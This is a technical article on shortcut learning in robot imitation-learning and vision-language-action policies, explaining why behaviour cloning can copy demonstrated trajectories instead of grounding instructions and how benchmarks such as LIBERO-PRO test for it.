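# Shortcut learning in imitation-learning policies: copying trajectories instead of task semantics, and how to detect it

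## Behaviour cloning, robot policies and what counts as a shortcut

Imitation learning methods teach a machine a skill from records of an expert performing it. The expert is usually a person, who steers a robot arm by remote control or drives a car while sensors record what happens. Behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, treats the records as labelled examples, with the sensor readings at each moment as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. It then uses supervised learning to fit a function, called the policy, that predicts the action from the readings.

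Robots that run such policies can fold laundry and clean kitchens, but a policy may reproduce the demonstrated movements without having learned which object, goal or relation they served. It then carries out a familiar movement where the task calls for a different one. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish learning "how" an expert solves a task from learning "why" the expert behaves that way. Behaviour cloning addresses how, while a separate branch, inverse reinforcement learning, addresses why by trying to infer the expert's objective. Users of cloned policies nevertheless tend to expect behaviour that would require learning both.

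### The loss and one training example

Write $o_t$ for what the robot's sensors record at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the expert's action. Most current policies predict an action chunk, a short run of future actions $a_{t:t+H}$, instead of a single action. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

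Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise the probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns to the expert's chunks, averaged over the dataset $D$. Simpler versions minimise the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions. Both objectives measure agreement with the recording and have no term for task success.

A training example from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, has these parts:

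| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main-camera image | A basket and several groceries, among them a bottle of salad dressing |
| Wrist-camera image | The same scene from a camera beside the gripper |
| Instruction | "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" |
| Target action chunk | A short run of successive actions, each of seven numbers: three move the gripper, three turn it, one opens or closes it |

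The length of the chunk varies between models. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, then the policy receives new images and predicts again. Many policies also take the robot's joint angles as input. Nothing in the example marks the bottle as the reason for the movement, and the target would be the same list of numbers if the demonstrator had been aiming at a spot on the table.

### How policies generate actions

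If one demonstrator reaches round the left of an obstacle and another round the right, a policy that predicts the average of the two drives straight into it. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) addresses this by generating actions much as image generators produce pictures. Training adds noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. On the robot, the policy starts from random numbers and removes the estimated noise step by step until an action sequence remains. This can be slow because high-quality actions typically need nearly 100 steps, according to *STEP* (2026).

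Flow matching, a variant of diffusion, can manage with far fewer. Take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

As $\tau$ grows, the mixture travels in a straight line from pure noise to the demonstrated chunk, at the constant velocity $A-\epsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the observation and the instruction, and learns to predict that velocity under a squared-error loss:

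$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o_t, \ell) - (A-\epsilon) \big\|^2$$

To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps of size $\delta$, so that $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta$. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 0.1. The starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the movement only through the predicted velocity (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing Is Not Reaching*).

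Diffusion and flow matching, as used in these policies, are forms of behaviour cloning. They represent the spread of demonstrated movements better than plain regression, but they are still trained to reproduce the demonstrated action chunks, and the training data contain no more information about what the movements were for.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

Engineers build a vision-language-action (VLA) model by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and training it further on robot demonstrations to output actions. The vision-language model already associates the word "ketchup" with pictures of bottles, whereas for a policy trained from scratch the word is only a label on some of its demonstrations. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the term "semantic grounding"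 for linking instructions to objects, properties and relations in a scene. The hope is that VLA models inherit this ability and that it guides the arm's movements. Both assumptions need testing, since a model might locate the ketchup correctly and still reach somewhere else.

A few models recur in the experiments on copying. One is the open model described in *OpenVLA* (2024), which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations. It takes one image and an instruction and outputs an action as tokens, the units in which language models produce text. To do this, it divides the range of each of the action's seven numbers into 256 bins. It is trained with the same next-token prediction loss as language models.

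π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a much smaller "action expert", which generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching. Its successor π0.5 builds on that design and widens the training data. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as web images and other kinds of robot, and the finished model could clean kitchens in homes that were absent from the data. *GR00T N1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, with 2.2 billion parameters and chunks of 16 actions that it generates in four steps. Later experiments use a newer version, GR00T-N1.7.

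Researchers generally fine-tune such a model on a benchmark's own demonstrations before testing it. A failure on the benchmark is therefore evidence about the fine-tuned policy, and the same base model might behave better after other training. π0.5 performs well in unfamiliar homes, but after fine-tuning on LIBERO it often goes to the place where an object used to be. In their 2025 paper on π0.5, Black and colleagues observed that researchers still typically evaluated VLA models in environments close to the training data.

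### Distribution shift

A policy can predict an expert's recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail when it controls the robot. In training, every observation comes from a run that the expert controlled, but on the robot, the policy's own actions determine what the cameras record next. If a small error leaves the gripper a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator had it, the next image differs slightly from the training images, the next prediction is a little worse, and the arm drifts further off. This problem, in which the policy's own errors take it to states that the demonstrations never showed, is called distribution shift.

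In their paper on π0, Black and colleagues argue that training only on high-quality demonstrations does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes, because such demonstrations rarely contain any. They therefore train first on a broad collection of data of uneven quality, then on carefully chosen demonstrations.

In machine learning, "distribution shift" also refers more broadly to any difference between training and test data. The drift can occur without any outside change, even on the exact task the policy was trained on.

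A policy that has learned a shortcut can fail from the first step, before errors have had time to accumulate. If someone moves the target across the table before the robot starts, such a policy heads the wrong way in its first action chunk, though the rest of the run may look competent. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned π0.5 policy that was supposed to put a plate on a cabinet. It cleanly grasped a bowl and put that there instead, as in its demonstrations. Training a policy to recover from slips helps against drift, but it doesn't teach the policy to choose the plate.

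### What counts as a shortcut

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts decision rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works in all three cases.

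Their illustration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned location instead of shape, and nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended feature.

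Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the definition in symbols. Let $L_{in}$ be the average loss on data like those in training, $L_{out}$ the loss on changed data, $\theta^*$ the intended solution and $\theta_s$ the shortcut. Then

$$L_{in}(\theta_s) \approx L_{in}(\theta^*), \qquad L_{out}(\theta_s) \gg L_{out}(\theta^*)$$

The standard check for overfitting is to measure the loss on held-out demonstrations. This cannot expose a shortcut, because the regularity the shortcut relies on also holds in those demonstrations.

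The star and moon example has a counterpart in imitation learning. Suppose fifty people demonstrate "pick up the red cup", always with the red cup on the left of the table and a blue one on the right. One policy learns to find the red cup in the image and reach for it. Another learns to reach left whenever it gets that instruction, because the demonstrators always did. The two policies make the same movement and incur the same loss on every demonstration and in every new scene with the same arrangement. If someone swaps the cups, the first policy reaches right for the red cup, while the second still reaches left and picks up the blue one.

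Chen and colleagues call the first kind of policy grounded and idealise the second as a lookup, in which the instruction selects a familiar family of trajectories. The second kind may still use its camera to guide the gripper over the last few centimetres to whatever stands on the left, so seeing a policy track an object is weak evidence that it chose the object for the right reason.

### When copying is correct

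Copying a trajectory is not always a fault. In some tasks the precise trajectory matters, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, while in others a different path to a similar result is valid. A robot that learns a dance should reproduce the movement, not just reach the final pose. A prescribed order of steps is also part of the task. For example, a robot that must disinfect a tray before laying instruments on it should not reverse the two steps.

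The order of steps can also be an accident of the recordings. If the people who cleared a table always happened to take the plate before the cup, a policy that reaches for the plate's usual place when there is no plate has copied their habit. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, and for robots it is often unclear.

Copying a demonstrated trajectory is an error when the correct action depends on some feature of the scene or the request and the policy's action does not. A workable test is to ask what the demonstrator would have done if the scene or the request had been different. The dancer would have made the same gesture wherever the cup stood, but the person who picked up the red cup would have reached elsewhere if it had been moved or another cup had been requested. Recordings of a single arrangement show only what the demonstrator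 did in that arrangement, so they cannot settle which case applies.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence about copying in VLA models comes from LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study lifelong learning, that is, whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can reuse old skills and keep them. It has 130 simulated tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Work on VLA models usually reports four suites of ten tasks:

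- **Spatial:** the robot puts a bowl on a plate. Two identical bowls are present, and only their position tells them apart.
- **Object:** the robot picks up a different object in each task and places it in a basket.
- **Goal:** the objects and their layout stay the same, and the goal changes from task to task.
- **Long:** the tasks take longer and involve several steps.

Fixed layouts suited the original purpose of letting Liu and colleagues vary one kind of knowledge at a time, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a policy understands its task. In an example scene file from their paper, the bowl always starts within a five-centimetre square and at the same angle, the plate within another such square, and the cabinet within two centimetres. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks keep the training tasks' instruction, objects, surroundings and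 success condition. Only the starting positions change, by amounts they describe as too subtle to see.

The usual evaluation consists of 50 attempts at each task, or 500 per suite, and many policies succeed in more than 90 per cent of them. Either of the two cup policies could score that well.

In one of the original LIBERO experiments, Liu and colleagues compared policies that received an encoding of the full task description with policies that received only an encoded task number, and the descriptions brought no improvement. This shows that such policies may need an instruction only to identify which of the demonstrated tasks to perform. The result does not carry over directly to today's VLA models, because the networks tested were far smaller and learned the tasks in sequence. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, an altered version that moves objects and changes goals, because high scores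 on the original could come from memorised movements.

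## Why the training loss cannot tell copying from understanding

In a version of the red-cup example with 100 demonstrations, the red cup always stands 20 centimetres left of the table's centre and the blue cup 20 centimetres right of it. For simplicity, the policy outputs a single number, the sideways position to which the gripper should move, with positions on the left counted as negative. Because people are imprecise, their recorded positions vary around an average of −20 centimetres, with a variance of 1 square centimetre.

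The cup-seeking policy and the left-going policy both output −20 on every demonstration, with a mean squared error of 1. Once someone swaps the cups, the correct output becomes +20. The cup-seeking policy still has an error of 1, but the left-going policy misses by 40 centimetres and its error rises to 1,601.

Many other policies share the same training loss. Write $r$ for the position of the red cup and consider every policy of the form

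$$\hat{x} = w\,r + (1-w)(-20)$$

With $w=1$ the policy follows the cup, with $w=0$ it goes left regardless, and values in between mix the two rules. In the demonstrations $r$ is always −20, so every value of $w$ gives the same output and the same loss. The gradient with respect to $w$ is zero, and gradient descent leaves $w$ wherever it started. Another 900 demonstrations with the same layout would not change this. Replacing one of the original 100 with a swapped demonstration would, because it adds $16(1-w)^2$ to the average loss, which is smallest at $w=1$. (A large network might memorise that one demonstration as an exception, so in practice one is unlikely to be enough.)

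D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They identify this as a key reason models do unexpectedly badly after deployment, since people often treat such predictors as equivalent. In the cup example, the labels are all correct and the intended policy is among the best solutions, but the loss does not distinguish it from the others.

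The cup's position varies by a centimetre or two across real demonstrations. This raises the loss of a policy that always moves to the same point, but not the loss of a policy that reaches for whichever cup is on the left.

### Grounded and lookup policies

Chen and colleagues give a formal account of the same problem for policies that take instructions. They use conditional entropy, $H(T\mid x)$, which measures how much uncertainty about the task $T$ remains once $x$ is known. With ten equally common tasks, the uncertainty at the outset is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. In LIBERO's training data the instruction $\ell$ removes nearly all of it, and so, in most suites, does the scene $s$:

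$$H(T\mid \ell)\approx 0, \qquad H(T\mid s)\approx 0$$

The Goal suite is an exception to the second condition. All its tasks share one layout, so the scene removes none of the 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the task, and the policy has to use the instruction. In the other suites, either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task.

A clear instruction should identify the task, but this becomes a problem when all the demonstrations of that task follow nearly the same path. Once the policy has identified the task, it can reproduce the motion without locating anything in the scene.

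Chen and colleagues write the grounded policy as

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big)$$

Here $r(\ell)$ is whatever the instruction refers to, such as the red cup, and $g$ locates it in the current scene. The action depends on the result, so it changes when the cup moves. The lookup policy is

$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big), \qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

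The function $f$ turns an instruction into a vector, $d$ measures the distance between two vectors, and $k(\ell)$ selects the demonstrated instruction nearest to the one given. The policy then performs the motion paired with that instruction. The scene $s$ does not appear on the right-hand side.

Such a policy handles paraphrases well because their vectors lie close to the original instruction's. If two objects swap places but the instruction stays the same, the key $k(\ell)$ does not change, so the policy repeats the original motion, which is now wrong. Given an instruction that nobody demonstrated, it produces the motion for the nearest demonstrated instruction.

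Whether a dataset can separate the two policies depends on its conditional action support, $\mathrm{supp}_D(A\mid\ell)$, the set of expert trajectories in the dataset $D$ for the instruction $\ell$. If this set contains one family of similar trajectories, both policies fit the data. If the same instruction requires reaching left in some scenes and right in others, a lookup can represent both motions but cannot choose between them. The scenes must also look different enough to determine which motion is correct.

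### What flow matching permits

The argument carries over to flow matching, the objective behind π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Its squared-error loss is smallest when the predicted velocity equals the average of the targets $A-\epsilon$, given everything the network can see:

$$v^*(A^\tau,\tau\mid o,\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,o,\ell\big]$$

If the instruction key nearly determines the demonstrated motion, the observation $o$ adds little, and the average barely changes when the key takes the place of both observation and instruction:

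$$\mathbb{E}\big[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,o,\ell\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,k(\ell)\big]$$

An extreme case shows why. Suppose every demonstration under $\ell$ contains exactly the same actions, $A_\ell$. The mixture is then $A^\tau=\tau A_\ell+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, and solving for the noise gives

$$A_\ell-\epsilon=\frac{A_\ell-A^\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The best possible velocity points from the current mixture straight towards the memorised actions, and the camera image appears nowhere in the formula.

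Chen and colleagues' derivation treats the whole trajectory as the output. A real policy predicts a short chunk, so it needs its cameras or joint angles to track how far the motion has progressed, and it also has to correct for small shifts in position. It can therefore use vision constantly and still choose the motion by lookup. The derivation also shows only that the objective permits a lookup, and does not prove that training produces one.

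### Why more of the same does not help

Extra demonstrations from the same trajectory family do not broaden the conditional action support. Chen and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the LIBERO demonstrations, with the number of training steps fixed. They then evaluated each policy on LIBERO-PRO scenes where objects had swapped positions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

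| Suite | Original scenes, all data | Swapped, 25% of data | Swapped, 50% | Swapped, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.0 | 53.6 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Object | 97.8 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 23.8 |
| Goal | 93.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 40.2 |
| Long | 94.4 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

Quadrupling the data barely changed the success rates on three of the suites. The rate on Object fell, but that drop may be chance, since there was only one training run per data size. The rates are well above zero, which suggests that the policies do more than look up memorized trajectories. The same team also compared 25 and 100 demonstrations per object on a real arm, all in a single layout. With objects at unfamiliar positions, the policy trained on the smaller dataset succeeded in 1 of 50 trials, and the one trained on the larger dataset succeeded in 3.

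Rewarding a policy for success instead of for matching the recordings does not remove the problem if the scenes stay the same, because both cup policies succeed in them. Chen and colleagues trained the ordinary π0.5 policy further with reinforcement learning on LIBERO's training scenes and instructions. Its success rates on swapped positions and changed goals all stayed within 4 points of their earlier values.

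Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, distinguish two ways in which a dataset can make a shortcut sufficient. Let $d$ be a decision the policy has to make, $e$ the evidence that ought to settle it, and $s$ now a shortcut cue. Mutual information, $I$, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(d;e\mid s)=I(d;e)-R$$

where $R$ is the part of the evidence's information that the shortcut already supplies. When the left-hand side is zero, a policy that has the cue gains nothing by consulting the evidence.

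Under what they call collinearity, the evidence is informative, but the shortcut carries the same information. For example, the operator reaches for the target object, so it fills the wrist camera's view, and a policy can go for whatever looks largest there. Under degeneracy, the decision never varies. In successful demonstrations the gripper always closes and then lifts, so a policy may lift even when it has grasped nothing.

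The 100 red-cup demonstrations are degenerate because the demonstrator always goes left. Adding 100 demonstrations of "pick up the blue cup", with the blue cup always on the right, makes the combined set collinear, because the wording now predicts the direction just as accurately as the cups' positions do. More recordings of either kind keep the left-hand side at zero. Collinearity can sometimes be easy to break, for instance by inserting a decoy object into the wrist camera's images while keeping the recorded action correct. To fix degeneracy, someone has to record the missing case, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp.

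### Datasets pooled from separate collections

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that large pretraining collections share this problem with fine-tuning sets like LIBERO, which are small and uniform by design. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes that many groups collected independently. The tests ran in a simulator that reproduces scenes from two of the pool's sub-datasets. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, all three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task found only in the other.

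To measure how varied the pool is, they took 27 of its sub-datasets and used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a vector $z$. Their diversity score for a sub-dataset is

$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\|z-z'\|^2}\big]}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ come from two randomly chosen episodes and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The score is high when the images are spread out. Every sub-dataset scored far below standard image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset whose makers aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower. The sub-datasets also hardly overlap: of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one of them. Most contain fewer than ten distinct tasks.

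Xing and colleagues divide the factors that shape an observation into task-relevant ones $u$, such as the object's position and the instruction, and task-irrelevant ones $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint and the background. The correct action depends only on $u$. If $u$ and $v$ vary independently in the training data, the viewpoint carries no information about the action, but if they are correlated, the policy can predict the action from the viewpoint instead of from the task.

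The strength of the correlation is measured by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

Consider two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and suppose the factors are independent within each. Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an example came from, which is worth exactly 1 bit about the task. The entropy of each factor over the whole dataset is its average entropy within the sub-datasets plus 1 bit. Substituting gives

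$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

If every factor takes $k$ equally likely values in each sub-dataset, each of the four entropies is $\log_2 k$, and the formula becomes $1/(1+\log_2 k)$.

| Values per factor, $k$ | Normalised mutual information | Mutual information | Uncertainty about $u$ once $v$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
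| 16 | 1/5 | 1 bit | 4 bits |

The mutual information stays at 1 bit however large $k$ becomes, so the viewpoint identifies the sub-dataset just as reliably. The normalised value falls because the viewpoint leaves more of the task undetermined as $k$ grows, whereas Xing and colleagues take the fall to mean that diversity weakens the spurious correlation. When $k=1$, a policy can fit everything from the viewpoint alone, but when $k=16$ the viewpoint leaves 16 possible tasks, and the policy must get the remaining 4 bits from the instruction and the objects.

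This makes task diversity more valuable than viewpoint diversity. If each sub-dataset has one task and 16 viewpoints, the normalised value drops to 1/3, even though every viewpoint still fully determines the task.

### Where the assumptions fail

Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the normalised mutual information for sub-datasets that share some values, and it falls to zero when the overlap is complete. The bound holds only if the shared values are about equally frequent in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories use the same two cameras and the same two tasks. One uses the left camera in 90 per cent of its recordings and, independently, performs the first task in 90 per cent. For the other, both figures are 10 per cent. The overlap is complete, so the bound gives 0, but the normalised mutual information is about 0.32. Pooled datasets therefore need to have tasks and viewpoints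 in common and in similar proportions.

The formulas also cover only two sub-datasets. With $m$ fully separate sub-datasets of equal size, the same calculation gives $\log_2 m/(\log_2 m+\log_2 k)$, which increases with $m$, so adding more separate sub-datasets strengthens the correlation. For $k=16$, the value is 0.2 with two sub-datasets and about 0.54 with 27, the number in the Open X-Embodiment selection.

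Independence within each sub-dataset is the weakest assumption. Xing and colleagues show examples from Open X-Embodiment that violate it, where one sub-dataset behaves like several smaller ones. In CMU Stretch, the scene and the task change together. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moving in the background altered the view over time, while the recorded task also changed.

They tested the consequence with MiniVLA, a VLA model with under a billion parameters. They raised the number of viewpoints in a LIBERO training set from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on pairings of task and viewpoint not seen in training fell to zero.

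### Crossing viewpoint and task

Xing and colleagues' main simulated experiments used LIBERO's Spatial suite. They recorded one group of tasks from one range of camera angles and another group from a different range, with 200 demonstrations per task. They trained MiniVLA, π0 and a Diffusion Policy without language input on the combined data, and tested each group of tasks from the other group's angles. They had removed the second bowl from each scene, so a policy could tell where to go from the position of the remaining one. A policy that relied on the viewpoint went to where the bowl had stood in training.

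Widening the range of angles within each group, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised all three models' success rates from zero. More bowl positions per group helped MiniVLA and π0 but not the Diffusion Policy. As conditions improved, the models stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed, so an intermediate policy could fail without taking the shortcut. Xing and colleagues chose the angles to capture the transition, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their usual size. Wider ranges also brought the training views closer to the test views, which may have helped by itself.

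They repeated the test on a real arm with π0. Every demonstration had a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. The left camera recorded only demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" and the right camera only demonstrations of "place snack bag into the plate", with 20 of each. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. People scored each video 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous case and 0 for none. The average score was 0.6 and the success rate was 20 per cent. The policy tended to move the bag paired with the camera in training, whichever bag the instruction named.

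Adding demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both cameras, brought the shortcut score to 0 and the success rate to 75 per cent. This is a stronger result than the theory predicts, because each bag still appears from only one camera in the enlarged dataset. A policy could therefore fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and using the camera viewpoint to choose between the two bags. The training loss did not exclude this rule, but the network evidently did not learn it, possibly because following the instruction for every object is now the simpler rule.

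Where new recordings are too expensive, existing images can be altered. Xing and colleagues used an image-generation model to render each demonstration from the other camera's position, which lowered the shortcut score from 0.6 to 0.15 and raised success to 55 per cent. In another experiment, they always showed a banana from one camera on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon from the other camera on a bare table. They then cut the objects out of the images and swapped them. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. They did not report task success for these swaps, so the lower scores show that the policies relied less on the background, but not necessarily that they performed better.

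### What breaks the tie

When several rules fit the data equally well, the data alone do not determine which one a network learns. Xing and colleagues suggest that the size of the visible difference between sub-datasets matters. In a linear model that starts from zero weights, the first gradient for each factor is proportional to that factor's covariance with the correct action, so widening the gap between two sub-datasets in one factor scales up its gradient. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between sub-datasets than the instructions do, so by this argument a network would learn the visual cue first. This remains a hypothesis for VLA models, which are nonlinear and start from pretrained weights.

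In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) reproduced the viewpoint experiment with more models, using two Spatial tasks, each with its own camera angle. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl location. The table shows their results in per cent for the largest difference in angle, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success, training pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Shortcuts, crossed pairings |
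|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining of its action expert | 34 | 4 | 17 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |

The replication supports Xing and colleagues' finding for π0 and extends it to π0.5, but SmolVLA, a much smaller model, learned no shortcuts from the same demonstrations. Dataset structure therefore makes a shortcut available without determining whether a model learns it. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it succeeded in only a tenth of the crossed trials.

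Pretraining on robot data made a clear difference in a second simulator, where the background colour predicted which side to place a block on. The pretrained SmolVLA took no shortcuts, while the version whose action expert started from random weights took the shortcut in every crossed trial. On a real robot, however, where both the cup's colour and a towel in the background were tied to the task, SmolVLA followed the cue in 27.5 per cent of crossed trials.

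Gerigk and colleagues also examined three of the models by blocking, one layer at a time, the connections from the action-generating part to the image or the instruction. In all three, visual information in the early layers moved the internal state towards the action that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back in later layers. In the models more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

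Policies also follow some cues more often than others. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six robot models on data in which two parts of the instruction always went together, for example blue with star and red with cup. They then asked for a blue cup in a scene that contained only a blue star and a red cup. Neither object is correct, so the choice shows which word had more influence. Their score is the number of choices that followed one cue minus the number that followed the other, divided by the total of the two. For colour against object type, π0.5 scored 57 per cent, so about 79 per cent of those choices followed the colour. All six models favoured colour over object type, size and location.

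Colour's lead over the verb was under 7 points in five of the models, so colour dominates mainly among the words that describe the object. Still, a policy trained on tied cues is more likely to rely on one that is easy to see.

Varied data can also leave a narrower shortcut in place. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA to grasp one of five objects, each of which appeared in three of five regions of the table. A policy could no longer fit these demonstrations by making the same movement for each object, but it could fit them by checking the three regions where each object had appeared. When the researchers put objects in the two regions held out for each, success fell from 44 per cent to 0. The gripper ended within 5 centimetres of the requested object in 2 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent when the object was in a familiar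 region.

Placing the objects anywhere on the table removes even that rule, and the models still did not learn the task. SmolVLA succeeded in 2 per cent of trials after 10,000 demonstrations and 1 per cent after 100,000, while π0.5's success rate rose from 4 to 6 per cent. Some of these failures came from not locating or grasping objects reliably, since SmolVLA succeeded in only 15 per cent of trials with a single object on the table. Emukpere and colleagues also froze π0.5's vision encoder and trained only its action expert, which may have limited its performance.

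## Benchmarks that change which action is correct

A policy that reaches left whenever it is asked for the red cup passes any test in which the red cup is on the left. Repainting the table, dimming the lights or asking for "the crimson mug" leaves the demonstrated motion correct. Chen and colleagues call these nuisance changes. A counterfactual change, such as swapping the red cup with a blue one or asking for the blue cup, makes a different action correct. Testing for copying requires counterfactual changes, because a policy that looks for the red cup and one that always reaches left can both pass under nuisance changes.

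Their scheme classifies a change from $(s,\ell)$ to $(s',\ell')$ by two binary values, $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_a$. As before, $k(\ell)$ is the demonstrated instruction nearest to the given instruction $\ell$. The action that the task requires in scene $s$ is $a^*(s,\ell)$, ignoring incidental differences in how the arm moves. $\Delta_k$ is 1 if $k(\ell')$ differs from $k(\ell)$, so that a lookup policy would select a different motion, and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_a$ is 1 if $a^*(s',\ell')$ differs from $a^*(s,\ell)$, and 0 if the old action is still correct. The table classifies LIBERO-PRO's alterations by these two values.

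| | Required action stays the same ($\Delta_a=0$) | Required action changes ($\Delta_a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup selects the same motion** ($\Delta_k=0$) | Reworded instruction; altered look of objects; new surroundings | Swapped positions; new task whose wording is still nearest to the original instruction |
| **Lookup selects another motion** ($\Delta_k=1$) | Rewording that happens to lie nearer to another demonstrated instruction | New task whose wording is nearest to another demonstrated instruction |

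Chen and colleagues left out new surroundings because they did not have the files, and considered only rewordings that keep the same key. The definitions determine where the other two entries belong.

A lookup policy succeeds when neither the instruction nor the correct motion changes, and fails when only one of them does. When both change, it may succeed or fail. If the demonstrations covered both cups, a request for the blue cup in its usual place retrieves the right motion, and the policy passes without locating the cup. Swapping the cups' positions is a clearer test because the instruction stays the same but the old motion leads to the wrong place. Failing this test still doesn't prove copying, since a policy may recognise the moved cup but fail at an unfamiliar grasp.

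### The five changes in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues alter the original LIBERO tasks in five ways:

- **Object:** the colour, texture or size of objects changes.
- **Position:** objects start in different places.
- **Wording:** a paraphrase replaces the instruction.
- **Task:** the robot has to handle a different object or perform a different action, with elements that occur in the training data.
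- **Environment:** the background, lighting or textures of the surroundings change.

Testers can combine these changes freely, except for task changes, which they always apply alone because some combinations would be impossible to carry out. The usual evaluation applies one change at a time and runs 50 episodes of each task, as the original benchmark does.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reproduce the scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The position scores there come from a test that exchanges the places of objects. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates in per cent are:

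| Policy | Object | Wording | Environment | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 97 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 91 | 91 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 53 | 21 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores on the original LIBERO largely reflect memorised action sequences and layouts. The results in the position column support this for OpenVLA and π0, but π0.5 still succeeded in 38 per cent of swapped scenes in the Goal suite. A policy can also fail when its demonstrated motion remains correct. In the environment column, OpenVLA scored 98 per cent in new surroundings on Goal but 0 on Object. The results in the task column are unreliable because of a fault in the evaluation code.

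### Moving the target step by step

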